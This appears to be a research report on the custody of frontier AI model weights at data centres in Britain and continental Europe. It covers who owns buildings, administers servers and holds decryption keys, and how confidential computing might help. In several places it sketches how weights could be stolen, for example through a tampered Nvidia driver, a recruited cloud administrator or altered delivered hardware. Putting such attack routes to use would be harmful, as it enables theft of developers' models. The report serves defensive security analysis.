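The choice of building affects who controls the doors. If Google still processes British Gemini requests in a leased building, it has a landlord, just as CoreWeave does. Google says in its security papers that it adds its own physical protection in other companies' data centres, but the landlord would still control the outer entrance.

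British customers can use Gemini 3.8 Flash through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI application for businesses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* announced on 14 October 2026 that the application would store data and process requests to this model in the UK. Customers who write their own software use a separate service, the Agent Platform. According to Valle, Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash from Britain on that service in June. Google added processing in Canada and Japan for 3.8 Flash to the Agent Platform on 9 November, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced no British equivalent that autumn.

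The Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. They are closed, so Google has weights to protect in Britain, but they aren't its most capable models. A customer complained in a forum thread, *Vertex AI availability in europe-west2*, that 2.5 Flash was the only Gemini model then on offer in London. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* listed no British option for the more capable 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which it called a frontier model, and offered processing in the United States, in the European Union or on a "global" service. It offered the same choices for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon in November.

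Google Cloud says it may process requests to its global service at any of its locations in the world, so customers who choose that service have no guarantee about location. Argon's weights could therefore be in London, or at Waltham Cross, without Google offering a British service for it. An administrator whose application is set to the UK can still switch on some models that Google doesn't process there, after accepting a warning that requests will go to the global service, so the UK setting doesn't prove that the model is in Britain.

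### Could Google serve Claude from Britain?

Google Cloud also sells Claude, the model family of its competitor Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* covers a version in which Google operates the service, bills customers and sets the rules for handling their data. Google Cloud tells customers that they don't need to manage any machines, so Google must have Claude's weights on machines it administers. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it would lose money if the weights leaked.

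Customers can't choose to have their Claude requests processed in Britain. Google Cloud's table of locations for models from Anthropic and other partners lists the United States, the European Union, Belgium, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan. According to the release notes for Gemini Enterprise, its developer tools can't run Claude in single-country regions. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 run only on the global, American and EU services.

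Google may sometimes run Claude in Britain through its global service, but no public document shows that it does. Anthropic says the service sends requests to "any region with available capacity", and neither company says whether London is one of those regions. Anthropic manages a second version of the service. That version's name indicates who runs the service, but not who administers the machines that hold the weights.

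If Claude did run at Waltham Cross, Anthropic would be in the same position as Alder in Docklands, because its cloud operator could in principle read its weights. Google would also have a commercial reason to read them, because it trains competing models. Anthropic would have to rely on its contract with Google and on any technical protection the two companies had agreed on. They have published neither the contract nor details of any such protection.

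### Who can check on Google?

Google fills every role at Waltham Cross, so no other company there has to know whether its controls work. A developer that rents from CoreWeave can demand proof of which software a server is running and switch providers if CoreWeave refuses. For Gemini, Google is both developer and provider, so it would be demanding that proof from itself. Google has a strong interest in preventing a theft, but less interest in telling the public about a near miss.

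Google usually answers questions about access by pointing to outside audits. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm tests over several months whether a company's security controls worked as described. Google gives the full report to customers under a confidentiality agreement and publishes a shorter one, called SOC 3. It also has certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, a newer one for managing AI systems. Google Cloud customers can also turn on logs that show when Google's staff looked at their data.

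Audits can catch problems such as former employees still having working badges, but they mainly address whether customers' data are safe. An auditor can approve the way Google grants logins without testing whether a determined insider could copy Gemini. Each audit report applies only to the sites and services in its scope, so anyone relying on one should check that it includes Waltham Cross.

Anthropic has a better reason than most customers to question Google's controls, because it has its own model weights to protect. It could require tests beyond a standard audit as a condition of letting Google host Claude. Outsiders would learn little about Waltham Cross from these tests unless Claude ran there and the companies published the results.

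## Who controls access at the Nvidia–Deutsche Telekom cloud in Munich?

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, administers the machines of the Industrial AI Cloud at its Munich data centre through T-Systems, its subsidiary for business customers. Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software, and Polarise, a young German company, runs the power and cooling. The hardware could run an American frontier model, but there is no public sign that it does. T-Systems forwards requests for closed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to Microsoft's or Google's cloud. The only American model Telekom has named at the Munich site is an open-weight one from Nvidia.

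### What is in the data centre?

The data centre lies under the Tucherpark, a district beside the Eisbach stream, which supplies its cooling water. It dates from 1991, and the bank Hypovereinsbank used it until June 2024, according to Commerz Real's *Bavaria’s first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026). It has 10,700 square metres on six basement levels. People used to enter through a tunnel under the stream, but the conversion adds an above-ground entrance with a driveway for lorries.

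Telekom opened the site on 4 February 2026 with nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Kühn wrote in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*. Some are B200s, which are made for training and running large models, and the rest are RTX PRO 6000s, which are better suited to simulations and 3D graphics. Telekom hasn't published how many it has of each.

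A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples. Deutsche Telekom also lists 20 petabytes of storage and four fibre connections. Each connection apparently runs at 400 gigabits per second, as fast as the lines on CoreWeave's backbone.

Telekom gives the site's computing power as 0.5 exaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That looks tiny beside Epoch AI's estimate of 2.45 × 10²⁰ for Waltham Cross, but the two figures almost certainly refer to different kinds of arithmetic. One B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so

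5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (4.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 111 chips

would be enough to reach Telekom's figure. Telekom probably quotes the rate for the slower, more precise arithmetic that engineers need for simulations. The number of chips is a better comparison: about 10,000 in Munich against an estimated 133,000 at Waltham Cross.

### How large will the expansion be?

Customers were using a little over a third of the capacity when the site opened. T-Systems' chief executive, Ferri Abolhassan, told reporters that the capacity had sold out by November. Telekom then announced it would spend almost €250 million on more chips, on top of about €1 billion for the first stage. The company is adding a third floor and raising the site's capacity from 12 to 20 megawatts, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said customers had already booked the extra capacity,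 according to taz's *Digitale Infrastruktur in Deutschland*.

Reports differ on how many chips this will add. In June, osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich* reported a planned increase from 10,000 processors to 20,000. A November report by the news agency dpa, carried in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, also said the number of processors would double. Deutsche Telekom's own *AI demand rises* (2026) claims only that new B300 chips will join the B200s and double the number of chips "in this class", which leaves out the RTX PRO 6000s. Telekom would not give an exact number or a delivery date, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*.

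The electricity supply offers a rough check. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, so another 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers and need

1,250 × 14 kilowatts = 17,500 kilowatts = 17.5 megawatts

before any cooling. The expansion adds only 8 megawatts, enough for about 570 servers, or some 4,600 chips. Unless the first stage left a lot of power unused, the site will end up with nearer 15,000 chips than 20,000.

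The known customers are mostly industrial. Siemens runs simulations there, and Daimler Truck tests new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven, Abolhassan said. A German research project is training Soofi, an open-source language model with about 100 billion parameters. Both stages are booked, so an American developer that wanted to serve a popular model from Munich would probably have to wait for the third stage Telekom is planning or take over capacity from someone else.

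### Who runs the building and who runs the servers?

The German asset manager Commerz Real and the American property company Hines leased the data centre to Polarise in October 2025 for 13 years, longer than the first chips are likely to remain useful. The landlords call T-Systems the "anchor user", meaning the main customer, so Polarise may have others.

| Role | Company in Munich | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
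| Building owner | Commerz Real and Hines | The landlords' announcement of the lease |
| Facility operator | Polarise | Polarise's own account |
| Chip owner | Probably Deutsche Telekom | No clear public statement |
| Cloud operator | Deutsche Telekom, through T-Systems | Statements by Telekom, T-Systems and Nvidia |

Press reports disagree about how much Polarise is responsible for. When the site opened, heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* described Polarise as the partner that "installs and operates the hardware". If that included the servers, Polarise's staff would have administrator logins and could access any models running on them.

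The companies' accounts differ from Heise's. Polarise (2025) said it was responsible for the specialised infrastructure "up to the rack" and that Telekom would put the AI chips into operation. Deutsche Telekom had already said it would handle the data centres, operations, sales and security when it announced the project with Nvidia. Hacker, writing for Nvidia in *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud*, also attributes operations to Telekom. Polarise had good reason to describe its role generously, but it claimed responsibility only up to the rack. Heise probably meant the power and cooling equipment, or the physical installation of the servers.

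Some sources name Telekom as the operator and others name T-Systems. These accounts are compatible because, according to Kühn, T-Systems is responsible for the infrastructure and the cloud platform within the Telekom group. SAP, the German business-software company, adds its own platform and applications on top. Its staff may be able to see what customers enter into those applications, but they shouldn't need logins to the servers underneath.

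Telekom probably owns the chips, but none of the companies involved has said publicly who does. T-Systems says that it and Telekom renovated the data centre and "equipped it" with 10,000 chips, and Telekom describes the money for the expansion as its own investment. Both statements suggest that Telekom bought the chips. However, heise reported that Telekom was sharing the €1 billion cost of the first stage with partners, and T-Systems and Telekom could have equipped the data centre with leased chips.

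Polarise may also have its own chips in the building. *Polarise Secures Debt Financing in the High Double-Digit Millions* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that the company sells AI computing power from Munich and Oslo. In Munich, it could be reselling some of Telekom's capacity or running separate servers. If it runs separate servers, Polarise operates both the facility and the cloud for the customers on them, and T-Systems' promises don't cover those customers.

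### Who could get into the server rooms?

Polarise's technicians need access to the power and cooling equipment up to the racks, so some of them presumably work beside T-Systems' servers. T-Systems' staff would come in to replace parts. The landlords probably have some right of entry, as in most leases. Neither Polarise nor T-Systems has published its access rules, and the contract between them isn't public.

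Other people had access during construction. Abolhassan expected about 150 lorryloads of hardware and 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Robots from Agile Robots, one of the cloud's customers, were to help install the racks and lay the cable. An attacker could get altered equipment into the building through a delivery or a contractor, which is a reason to check servers before they receive any keys.

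Polarise holds the lease, so its finances affect the security of the rooms. The company was founded only in 2024 and has borrowed heavily to grow. Macquarie (2026) announced up to €117 million in financing for the Munich fit-out and for other data-centre and chip projects. Nemitz reported that in August 2026 a planned majority investment by SWI Stoneweg Icona Group fell through and SWI agreed to lend Polarise money instead.

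SWI would have gained control of Polarise under the original plan. As a lender, it might instead gain a say in who runs the power and cooling if Polarise failed, as DataVita's lenders might in Scotland. Telekom's servers would be hard to move at short notice, and its customers' models would stop running if the power went out. Telekom could protect itself with a right to take over the lease, but it hasn't said whether it has one.

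### Who is behind Deutsche Telekom?

In 2025 the German government and its development bank, KfW, together held more than a quarter of the shares in Telekom, which is a listed company. That stake gives the government influence over the choice of directors but, as with Global Switch's owner, does not give it a login to the systems.

Deutsche Telekom earned 78 per cent of its €119.1 billion revenue in 2025 outside Germany, according to its *Combined management report*. It owns roughly 53 per cent of the American mobile operator T-Mobile US, Converge Digest reported. T-Mobile US has no announced role in Munich, so its employees probably cannot access the servers there. However, American authorities have jurisdiction over this large Telekom subsidiary.

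Telekom says that European employees administer the data in Munich and that the data never leave Germany. It also claims that only German jurisdiction applies, according to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*. CoreWeave and Google have said less about the people who administer their British sites. But "European" could include T-Systems staff who log in from outside Germany, and Telekom hasn't said how many people have full control of a server.

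### What can Nvidia reach?

Nvidia writes software for several levels of the Munich cloud. T-Systems' *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025) lists Nvidia AI Enterprise, a package for building and running AI applications, and Run:ai, which assigns jobs to chips. The chips also depend on Nvidia's firmware, the software built into them, and on its drivers, which let the rest of the server use them.

| Nvidia software | What it does | What a tampered version could do |
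|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts and controls the chip | Read or change data in the chip's memory |
| Driver | Passes data and instructions to the chip | Copy weights as they load |
| Run:ai | Assigns jobs to chips | Start a job that the customer didn't request |

Writing this software does not give Nvidia an account on the servers. There is no public evidence that its employees can log in to the Munich machines, but neither Nvidia nor Telekom has published a document that rules it out. Manufacturers often help customers fix faults by requesting logs or joining a supervised remote session. The support contract would show whether T-Systems allows this and who supervises the sessions.

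Nvidia offers Run:ai in two forms. Either Nvidia hosts the control software in its own cloud and the customer's data centre connects to it, or the customer runs everything itself. The second form would fit Telekom's promises much better, but T-Systems hasn't said which form it uses.

To steal a model through an update, an insider at Nvidia would have to get malicious code into the driver and past the company's reviewers. T-Systems would then have to install it. The driver could read the weights as the server loaded them, but it would need to send a terabyte out over a network that Nvidia doesn't run. T-Systems could make that difficult by testing updates first and limiting outgoing traffic. A government with enough time and money might manage this, but recruiting one of T-Systems' administrators would be much simpler.

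Software bugs are a more ordinary danger. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The flaw could have let a customer with a malicious container take control of the server and reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix, but each cloud operator had to install it.

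In October 2026, vCluster Labs announced in *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) that it had helped Telekom put more Nvidia software into service in Munich. The software, DSX OS, runs AI data centres. vCluster's own product gives every customer what looks like a private cloud, where the customer's administrators can install programs and create accounts without seeing anyone else's.

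This separates customers from one another but not from T-Systems, which runs the shared layer underneath and creates the private clouds. If Alder rented servers in Munich, it would depend on T-Systems much as it depends on CoreWeave in Docklands. It would also have to trust vCluster's and Nvidia's code to keep the other customers out.

Nvidia has more power over the site's future than over its daily operation. It could withhold updates, licences or replacement parts, and Telekom couldn't easily switch suppliers because its customers' programs rely on Nvidia's software. The chips already in Munich would keep working for some time. Rhein-Zeitung reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the site would eventually also use chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity, but the expansion Telekom has announced uses only Nvidia chips.

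### Which American models does T-Systems offer?

T-Systems sells access to more than 30 models through a service called AI Foundation Services. Customers use one T-Systems key for all the models, but Telekom hosts only some of them. T-Systems' *Enterprise Trust*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, divides the catalogue into models that Telekom operates in Germany and models for which it forwards requests to another provider.

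| Model | Developer | Weights | Who runs it for T-Systems' customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | Telekom, in Germany |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open | Telekom, in Germany |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | Open | Telekom, in Germany |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | Microsoft |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | Google or Microsoft |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | Google |

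The division already appeared in version 1.2.0 of T-Systems' *AI Foundation Services*, from August 2026, which had 39 entries. Twelve ran in Germany on T Cloud, Telekom's own cloud. The other 27, including every Claude and Gemini model, ran on Microsoft's or Google's cloud. One of those 27 was a French model, Mistral Medium 3, so a developer's nationality does not indicate who has the weights.

T-Systems sells access to closed models such as Claude but never receives their weights, so its administrators couldn't copy them. It can cut off a German company by refusing it as a customer or cancelling its key. Customers' questions also pass through its systems on the way to the provider.

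### Does "T Cloud in Germany" mean Munich?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could be running in Munich, Biere or Magdeburg, or in several of these places at once. T-Systems says it runs the first group of models on "T Cloud Public and the Industrial AI Cloud", without saying which models run on which, and elsewhere on the same page it mentions only T Cloud Public. The certificate it cites covers data centres in Biere and Magdeburg, more than 400 kilometres north of Munich. The model needs only about 60 gigabytes, so a copy in Munich would fit on one of the 10,000 chips there.

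Abolhassan told reporters in November that there were 40 models in the factory, Bernhard wrote. That figure is close to the 39 entries in the August catalogue, most of which ran on other companies' machines, so he may have been counting everything that customers can reach through T-Systems, not only the models running in Munich.

In November Deutsche Telekom named "the open NVIDIA model Nemotron" and Soofi as examples of language models that customers use on the Munich site's infrastructure. This is the best evidence of an American model there, but the company didn't specify the version of Nemotron or whether T-Systems or a customer runs it.

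T-Systems holds its own copies of these open-weight models, wherever they are hosted. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under a licence that lets anyone run it, so T-Systems needs no login or key from OpenAI to run it in Germany. OpenAI can't see what T-Systems' customers do with the model or switch it off remotely. If OpenAI withdrew the model from its website, the copies in Germany would keep working.

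Customers still have to trust T-Systems with their prompts and with the model itself. T-Systems promises that it doesn't permanently store prompts and that neither Telekom nor a third party can view them. Its administrators run the machines that process those prompts, so the promise depends at least partly on internal controls. Someone with full control of a server could also replace the published weights with an altered version. A customer who rents a whole server can check the files against the originals, but one who only uses the shared service can't.

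The catalogue doesn't cover everything that runs in Munich. According to Abolhassan, customers can book the chips alone, with ready-made models from T Cloud, or with T-Systems managing the work. Customers that book only the chips can bring their own models, which would not appear in the catalogue. Telekom has named some customers as examples, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. An American developer could still be renting chips there without any public record.

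### What does Perplexity run there?

In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom said that Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, would use the Munich cloud to develop language models and to provide "in-country AI inference for German users and enterprises". Neither company named a model.

A year later, it is unclear whether Perplexity is using the site. Before the site opened, Abolhassan had named Perplexity among the companies involved with the cloud. But when Telekom announced the expansion in November 2026, Perplexity was not among the nine companies and institutes it gave as examples of users. The omission would be odd if such a well-known partner were active there, but it doesn't prove that Perplexity isn't using the site.

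If Perplexity does run a model in Munich, it is probably one of its own. Perplexity made the version of Sonar it released in early 2025 by further training Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, for search, and it kept the resulting weights private. If Perplexity ran such a model in Munich, T-Systems' administrators would be able to copy an American company's private model, although Sonar is not a frontier model.

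Perplexity also offers its subscribers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It doesn't have their weights, so it sends the questions to the developers or to a hyperscaler. A Perplexity server in Munich could search the web and collect the sources, then have Claude write the answer on a machine in another country. A German customer who wanted the in-country inference that Telekom announced would have to check which model was selected.

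## Where else in Europe are American frontier models served?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon serve closed American models from their own cloud regions in continental Europe. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Sweden and other countries, while Google and Amazon run Anthropic's Claude. The cloud company generally controls the building, the machines and the keys, so OpenAI and Anthropic give up most custody of those copies.

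Two other projects divide the roles differently. At Sines in Portugal, Microsoft uses Nscale's chips on a campus that a third company runs, but nobody has named the models that run there. OpenAI for Germany would bring in a German operator, but it doesn't appear to have launched.

### What does a promise about location cover?

Microsoft sells access to AI models through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud, and customers choose where their requests may be processed. With a *global* deployment, Microsoft may process a request in any Azure region that has the model. A *data zone* deployment keeps the request within a broad area, such as the United States or the EU. A *regional* deployment keeps it within a single Azure region, such as Sweden Central. Google offers the same choices for Claude but calls the middle one "multi-region".

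Stored files stay in the customer's part of the world under all three options, so a company can truthfully say it stores its data in Europe even when a server in Virginia processes its prompts.

These promises are about customers' requests, but they also help to locate the weights. A regional service needs a copy of the model in that region, and an EU service needs at least one somewhere in the zone. A global service may need no copy in Europe, even if the customer connects to a European address.

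In May 2026 Microsoft's EU data zone included regions in nine countries. Two of them, Norway and Switzerland, aren't EU members, although the company's region table described the zone as "any EU member nation". Microsoft can also add regions without notice, so a list of countries copied into a customer's contract may soon be out of date.

Regional processing isn't completely fixed either. *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes Microsoft's wording from September, which lets the company move requests between regions in the same "geography". Hamamoto treats Japan as one geography, and on that reading a request to Sweden Central would stay in Sweden. But in its region table, Microsoft also uses the word for much larger areas, such as Europe. A customer that needs its processing done in Sweden would have to ask Microsoft which meaning applies.

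### Which OpenAI models run in Sweden?

Microsoft opened its Swedish data centres in 2021, around Gävle, Sandviken and Staffanstorp. For pay-as-you-go customers, Sweden Central has a wider choice of region-bound OpenAI models than any other Azure region in Europe. These were the newest numbered GPT models that Microsoft listed in June 2026:

| Where Microsoft promised to process requests | Newest model | Date of that version |
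|---|---|---|
| Sweden Central, pay-as-you-go | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |
| Sweden Central, reserved capacity | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| UK South, reserved capacity | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 |
| EU data zone | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 |
| Anywhere in the world | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 |

Customers who insisted on hosting in Sweden therefore had to use a model at least six months old, while those who accepted hosting anywhere in the EU zone could use GPT-5.5.

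The entry for UK South is good evidence that Microsoft had a closed American model in Britain, because it couldn't offer GPT-5.4 there without a copy of the weights. CoreWeave's announcements about Crawley and Docklands contain no comparable evidence.

In July Microsoft added the GPT-5.6 models to its data zones. T-Systems' *Available Models* lists one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its server in Sweden and its processing in the EU. That probably means T-Systems created an EU data zone deployment in Microsoft's Sweden Central region. Microsoft could then process requests in any country in the zone, so the listing doesn't show that the weights are in Sweden.

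OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took longer to reach Europe. Microsoft announced only global and American processing for it at launch on 3 September. EUrouter's *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)* has since listed a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, through the EU data zone. EUrouter is a reseller, so its catalogue is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own table, but it could hardly sell a service Microsoft didn't provide. If the listing is right, one of OpenAI's most capable models is now served from somewhere in the zone.

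Microsoft itself operates OpenAI's models on Azure, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The weights are therefore on machines that Microsoft administers, and OpenAI's staff don't need logins in Sweden for the service to work. Microsoft almost certainly has the decryption keys, because it must load the weights whenever it starts a new server.

### Does Microsoft also run Claude in Sweden?

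Azure customers can also reach Claude through a Swedish address, but in July 2026 the model did not necessarily run in Sweden. InfoQ reported that the deployment was global, so Microsoft could send a request made in Stockholm to the United States. The only data zone for Claude was American. One consultant said that a big Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry for this reason.

The division of roles also differs from the one for OpenAI's models. In April, Sondre (2026), a user of Microsoft's help forum, wrote that Claude requests on Foundry went to Anthropic-hosted infrastructure. By June, customers could choose either Azure or Anthropic as the host, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). InfoQ reported that Anthropic operates the model even when Azure hosts it, and may review content that Anthropic's automatic safeguards flag.

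Anthropic is then in much the same position as Alder in Docklands, because it runs its own model on hardware that Microsoft controls.

Anthropic listed Foundry in Europe as "Coming 2026". T-Systems' November catalogue lists Microsoft as one of two providers of Claude Opus 5.5, so a European option may have become available since July.

### Where does Google run Claude?

Google lets customers set Belgium as the location for Claude, and Google has its own data-centre campus there, at Saint-Ghislain. This is good evidence that Claude's weights are in Belgium, but only for Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Google Cloud's page for the more capable Claude Opus 5 lists its European location as "multi-region". Google must have Opus 5's weights somewhere in the EU to offer that service, but it doesn't name the country. T-Systems lists the location of Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Google Cloud only as "Europe".

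The Belgian site may also serve customers outside Europe. Larbi and Nardini (2026), in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, describe how the global service sends requests to whichever region has spare chips. In their example, Google redirects traffic from its busy Iowa region to Belgium. A model's weights could therefore be in Belgium because Google needs the capacity, even if no European customer has asked for local processing.

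Customers pay more for a fixed location. Anthropic lists a 10 per cent surcharge for both the regional and the multi-region service on Google Cloud. Microsoft set a similar surcharge for Astra's American data zone, where a million input tokens cost $11 instead of $10.

Google administers the machines for the version of the service it operates. Anthropic manages the other version, but Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says the model still runs on Google's cloud, so the weights stay in Google's data centres either way.

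### What is known about Amazon?

Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service. There is less evidence about Amazon's European sites than about Microsoft's or Google's. Sondre wrote that Claude runs on Amazon's infrastructure in EU regions. InfoQ reported that Anthropic's guidance on where data stays covers Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not Foundry. Neither source names a city or a particular Claude model.

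Amazon's EU option has usually spread requests over several regions, such as Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris and Stockholm, and Amazon also sells a global option. The available options vary by model. A request sent to Frankfurt may therefore be processed elsewhere.

Amazon has been more open about custody, describing how it copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' questions away from Anthropic, but it also prevents Anthropic from inspecting the machines that hold its weights. Anthropic has to rely on Amazon's assurances or on audits to know that the weights are safe.

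All three cloud companies let customers bring their own encryption keys. Those keys protect the customer's stored files but don't give the customer control of the weights. To run the model, the cloud company still needs the key to it.

Microsoft and Amazon have the same mixed motives as Google. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, but both also develop competing models.

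### Who controls the chips at Sines?

Start Campus developed and runs the data-centre site at Sines, a port on Portugal's Atlantic coast south of Lisbon. Nscale owns the AI chips in the first building and Microsoft uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't mark Microsoft's use as speculative, though it did so for OpenAI's at Dalton and DeepMind's at Waltham Cross.

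Epoch AI estimates that the building has 33 megawatts for computing equipment and a capacity of 32,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of its estimate for Waltham Cross. It puts the number of Nvidia products at "12,600 GB300 NVL72s", but this must be a slip. An NVL72 is a cabinet with 72 chips, and Technology Magazine's *Nscale* gives the power of each cabinet at Sines as more than 130 kilowatts. So many cabinets would need at least

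12,600 × 130 kilowatts ≈ 1,640 megawatts,

which is more than the 1,200 megawatts planned for the entire campus. The figure makes sense as a number of chips. Epoch AI's total of 6.30 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, divided by 12,600, gives 5 × 10¹⁵, which is about what one B300 can do.

In a much larger second stage, Nscale plans to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, starting in late 2027. The Next Web's *A crypto miner became Europe’s most valuable AI startup in two years* reports a €695 million investment, with €465 million for a second, 200-megawatt building and the rest for shared infrastructure. That figure appears to exclude the chips, which would cost several billion euros.

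The planned power fits the number of chips:

200 megawatts ÷ 66,000 ≈ 3 kilowatts per chip,

a plausible figure for a Rubin chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 472,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, almost 15 times its present capacity. That is probably too early if Nscale only starts to deliver the chips late that year.

According to The Next Web, Nscale buys and installs the chips and manages the facility, while Microsoft handles the software and customers. Start Campus runs the wider site, so presumably its guards control the outer entrance and Nscale's technicians work in the data halls. The companies haven't published exactly how they divide responsibility.

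Microsoft's administrators probably have the main logins. Nscale may also have access to the servers' management controllers, which would let a dishonest Nscale employee tamper with a server in the same way as at CoreWeave's sites. Microsoft could check each server's software before sending it any keys, but it hasn't said whether it does this at Sines.

### Do OpenAI's models run at Sines?

There is no clear public evidence that these chips run OpenAI's models. The main reason to suspect they do is that Microsoft uses them for its cloud business, Azure, and OpenAI's models are among Azure's most important products. Technology Magazine also describes the hardware as suitable for running models as well as training them.

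The chips at Sines, Portugal, were due to go live by the end of March 2026, but in May Microsoft listed no Portuguese region among those that offered Foundry, and its list of countries in the EU data zone didn't include Portugal. So at that time, Microsoft hadn't told Foundry customers that it might process their requests at Sines.

The lists don't rule it out, because Microsoft can add a region without notice and its Copilot assistants also use OpenAI's models without going through a customer's Foundry account. Microsoft could equally be using the chips to train or run its own models. It could settle the question by adding a Portuguese region to its tables or by naming the site in an announcement about a model.

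### Has OpenAI for Germany launched?

OpenAI for Germany is a plan to give German public employees access to OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that is based in Germany but uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced the project in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026. The plan included expanding Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI chips, less than half the number at Telekom's Munich site when it opened.

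By late November 2026 there was no public sign of a launch. A ministry could be testing the service without announcing it, but the project is best treated as a plan until one of the companies announces a working service or names a customer.

Custody depends mainly on whether Delos Cloud, SAP's subsidiary, would receive the weights. Microsoft could install OpenAI's models on machines in Germany and let Delos Cloud's staff administer those machines. A European company would then have custody of a closed American model, and OpenAI would have to trust that company with it. Microsoft could instead keep control of the servers that hold the weights, even if they stood in Delos Cloud's building. Or Delos Cloud could forward questions to Azure, as T-Systems does, and never receive the weights.

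SAP and OpenAI haven't said publicly which of these they intend. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "the highest standards of sovereignty", which could describe any of them.

Delos Cloud would depend on Microsoft even if its own staff had all the logins, because Microsoft writes the Azure software. A malicious update could give somebody control of the machines running the model. T-Systems runs a similar risk with Nvidia's drivers in Munich. Delos Cloud could inspect updates before installing them, but its staff would struggle to check every change in software as large as Azure.

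### How do the sites compare?

The table covers access to the model weights, not to customers' files. Guards and maintenance contractors may have badges at any of these sites, but the companies generally don't name them.

| Site | Is a closed American model there? | Who can enter the room? | Who can administer the machines? | Who holds the keys to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in Sweden | Yes, OpenAI models up to at least GPT-5.2 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Almost certainly Microsoft |
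| Google Cloud in Belgium | Yes, Claude models up to at least Sonnet 4.6 | Google | Google | Almost certainly Google |
| Amazon's EU regions | Very probably Claude, but the sources name no city | Amazon and any landlords | Amazon | Probably Amazon |
| Sines | Unknown | Start Campus and Nscale, and probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft, perhaps also Nscale | Unknown, but probably Microsoft if it runs OpenAI's models there |
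| OpenAI for Germany | No sign of a launch | Unknown | Unknown: Delos Cloud, Microsoft or both | Unknown |

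## Can encryption keep the host away from the weights?

Encryption can keep a host's administrators away from the weights of a running model, but only if the hardware supports confidential computing and the developer sets it up carefully. It protects less well against someone who can open the server, and it can't stop the host from switching the machine off. Google sells confidential computing in Europe, but there is no public sign that an American developer relies on it there to protect a frontier model.

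### Why isn't ordinary encryption enough?

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit protects them from someone who steals a drive or taps a cable. It doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted weights. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 3, the chip has to multiply 0.5 by 3. Encryption might turn the 0.5 into 81,402, and multiplying that by 3 gives a meaningless result.

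Mathematicians have invented ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, known as homomorphic encryption. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), these methods aren't yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

On an ordinary server, the weights therefore stay readable in memory while the model runs. The *Security Model* that Canadian AI developer Cohere wrote for its customers warns that the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing is on.

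### How does a developer unlock a model on someone else's machine?

Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the server. The hardware encrypts this area's memory and disables the tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program, so even the host's operating system can't read what is inside. Before sending a key, the developer needs proof, called attestation, that the protected area is real and running the right software.

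Suppose Alder rents a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes what the hardware does, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the key is transferred.

1. Nvidia builds a secret signing key into each chip at the factory. The host can't read this key, and neither can any software on the server.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in it. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint.
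3. The AI chips and the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, produce signed reports that identify the hardware and include the fingerprint. The protected area also creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public one in the report and keeps the private one.
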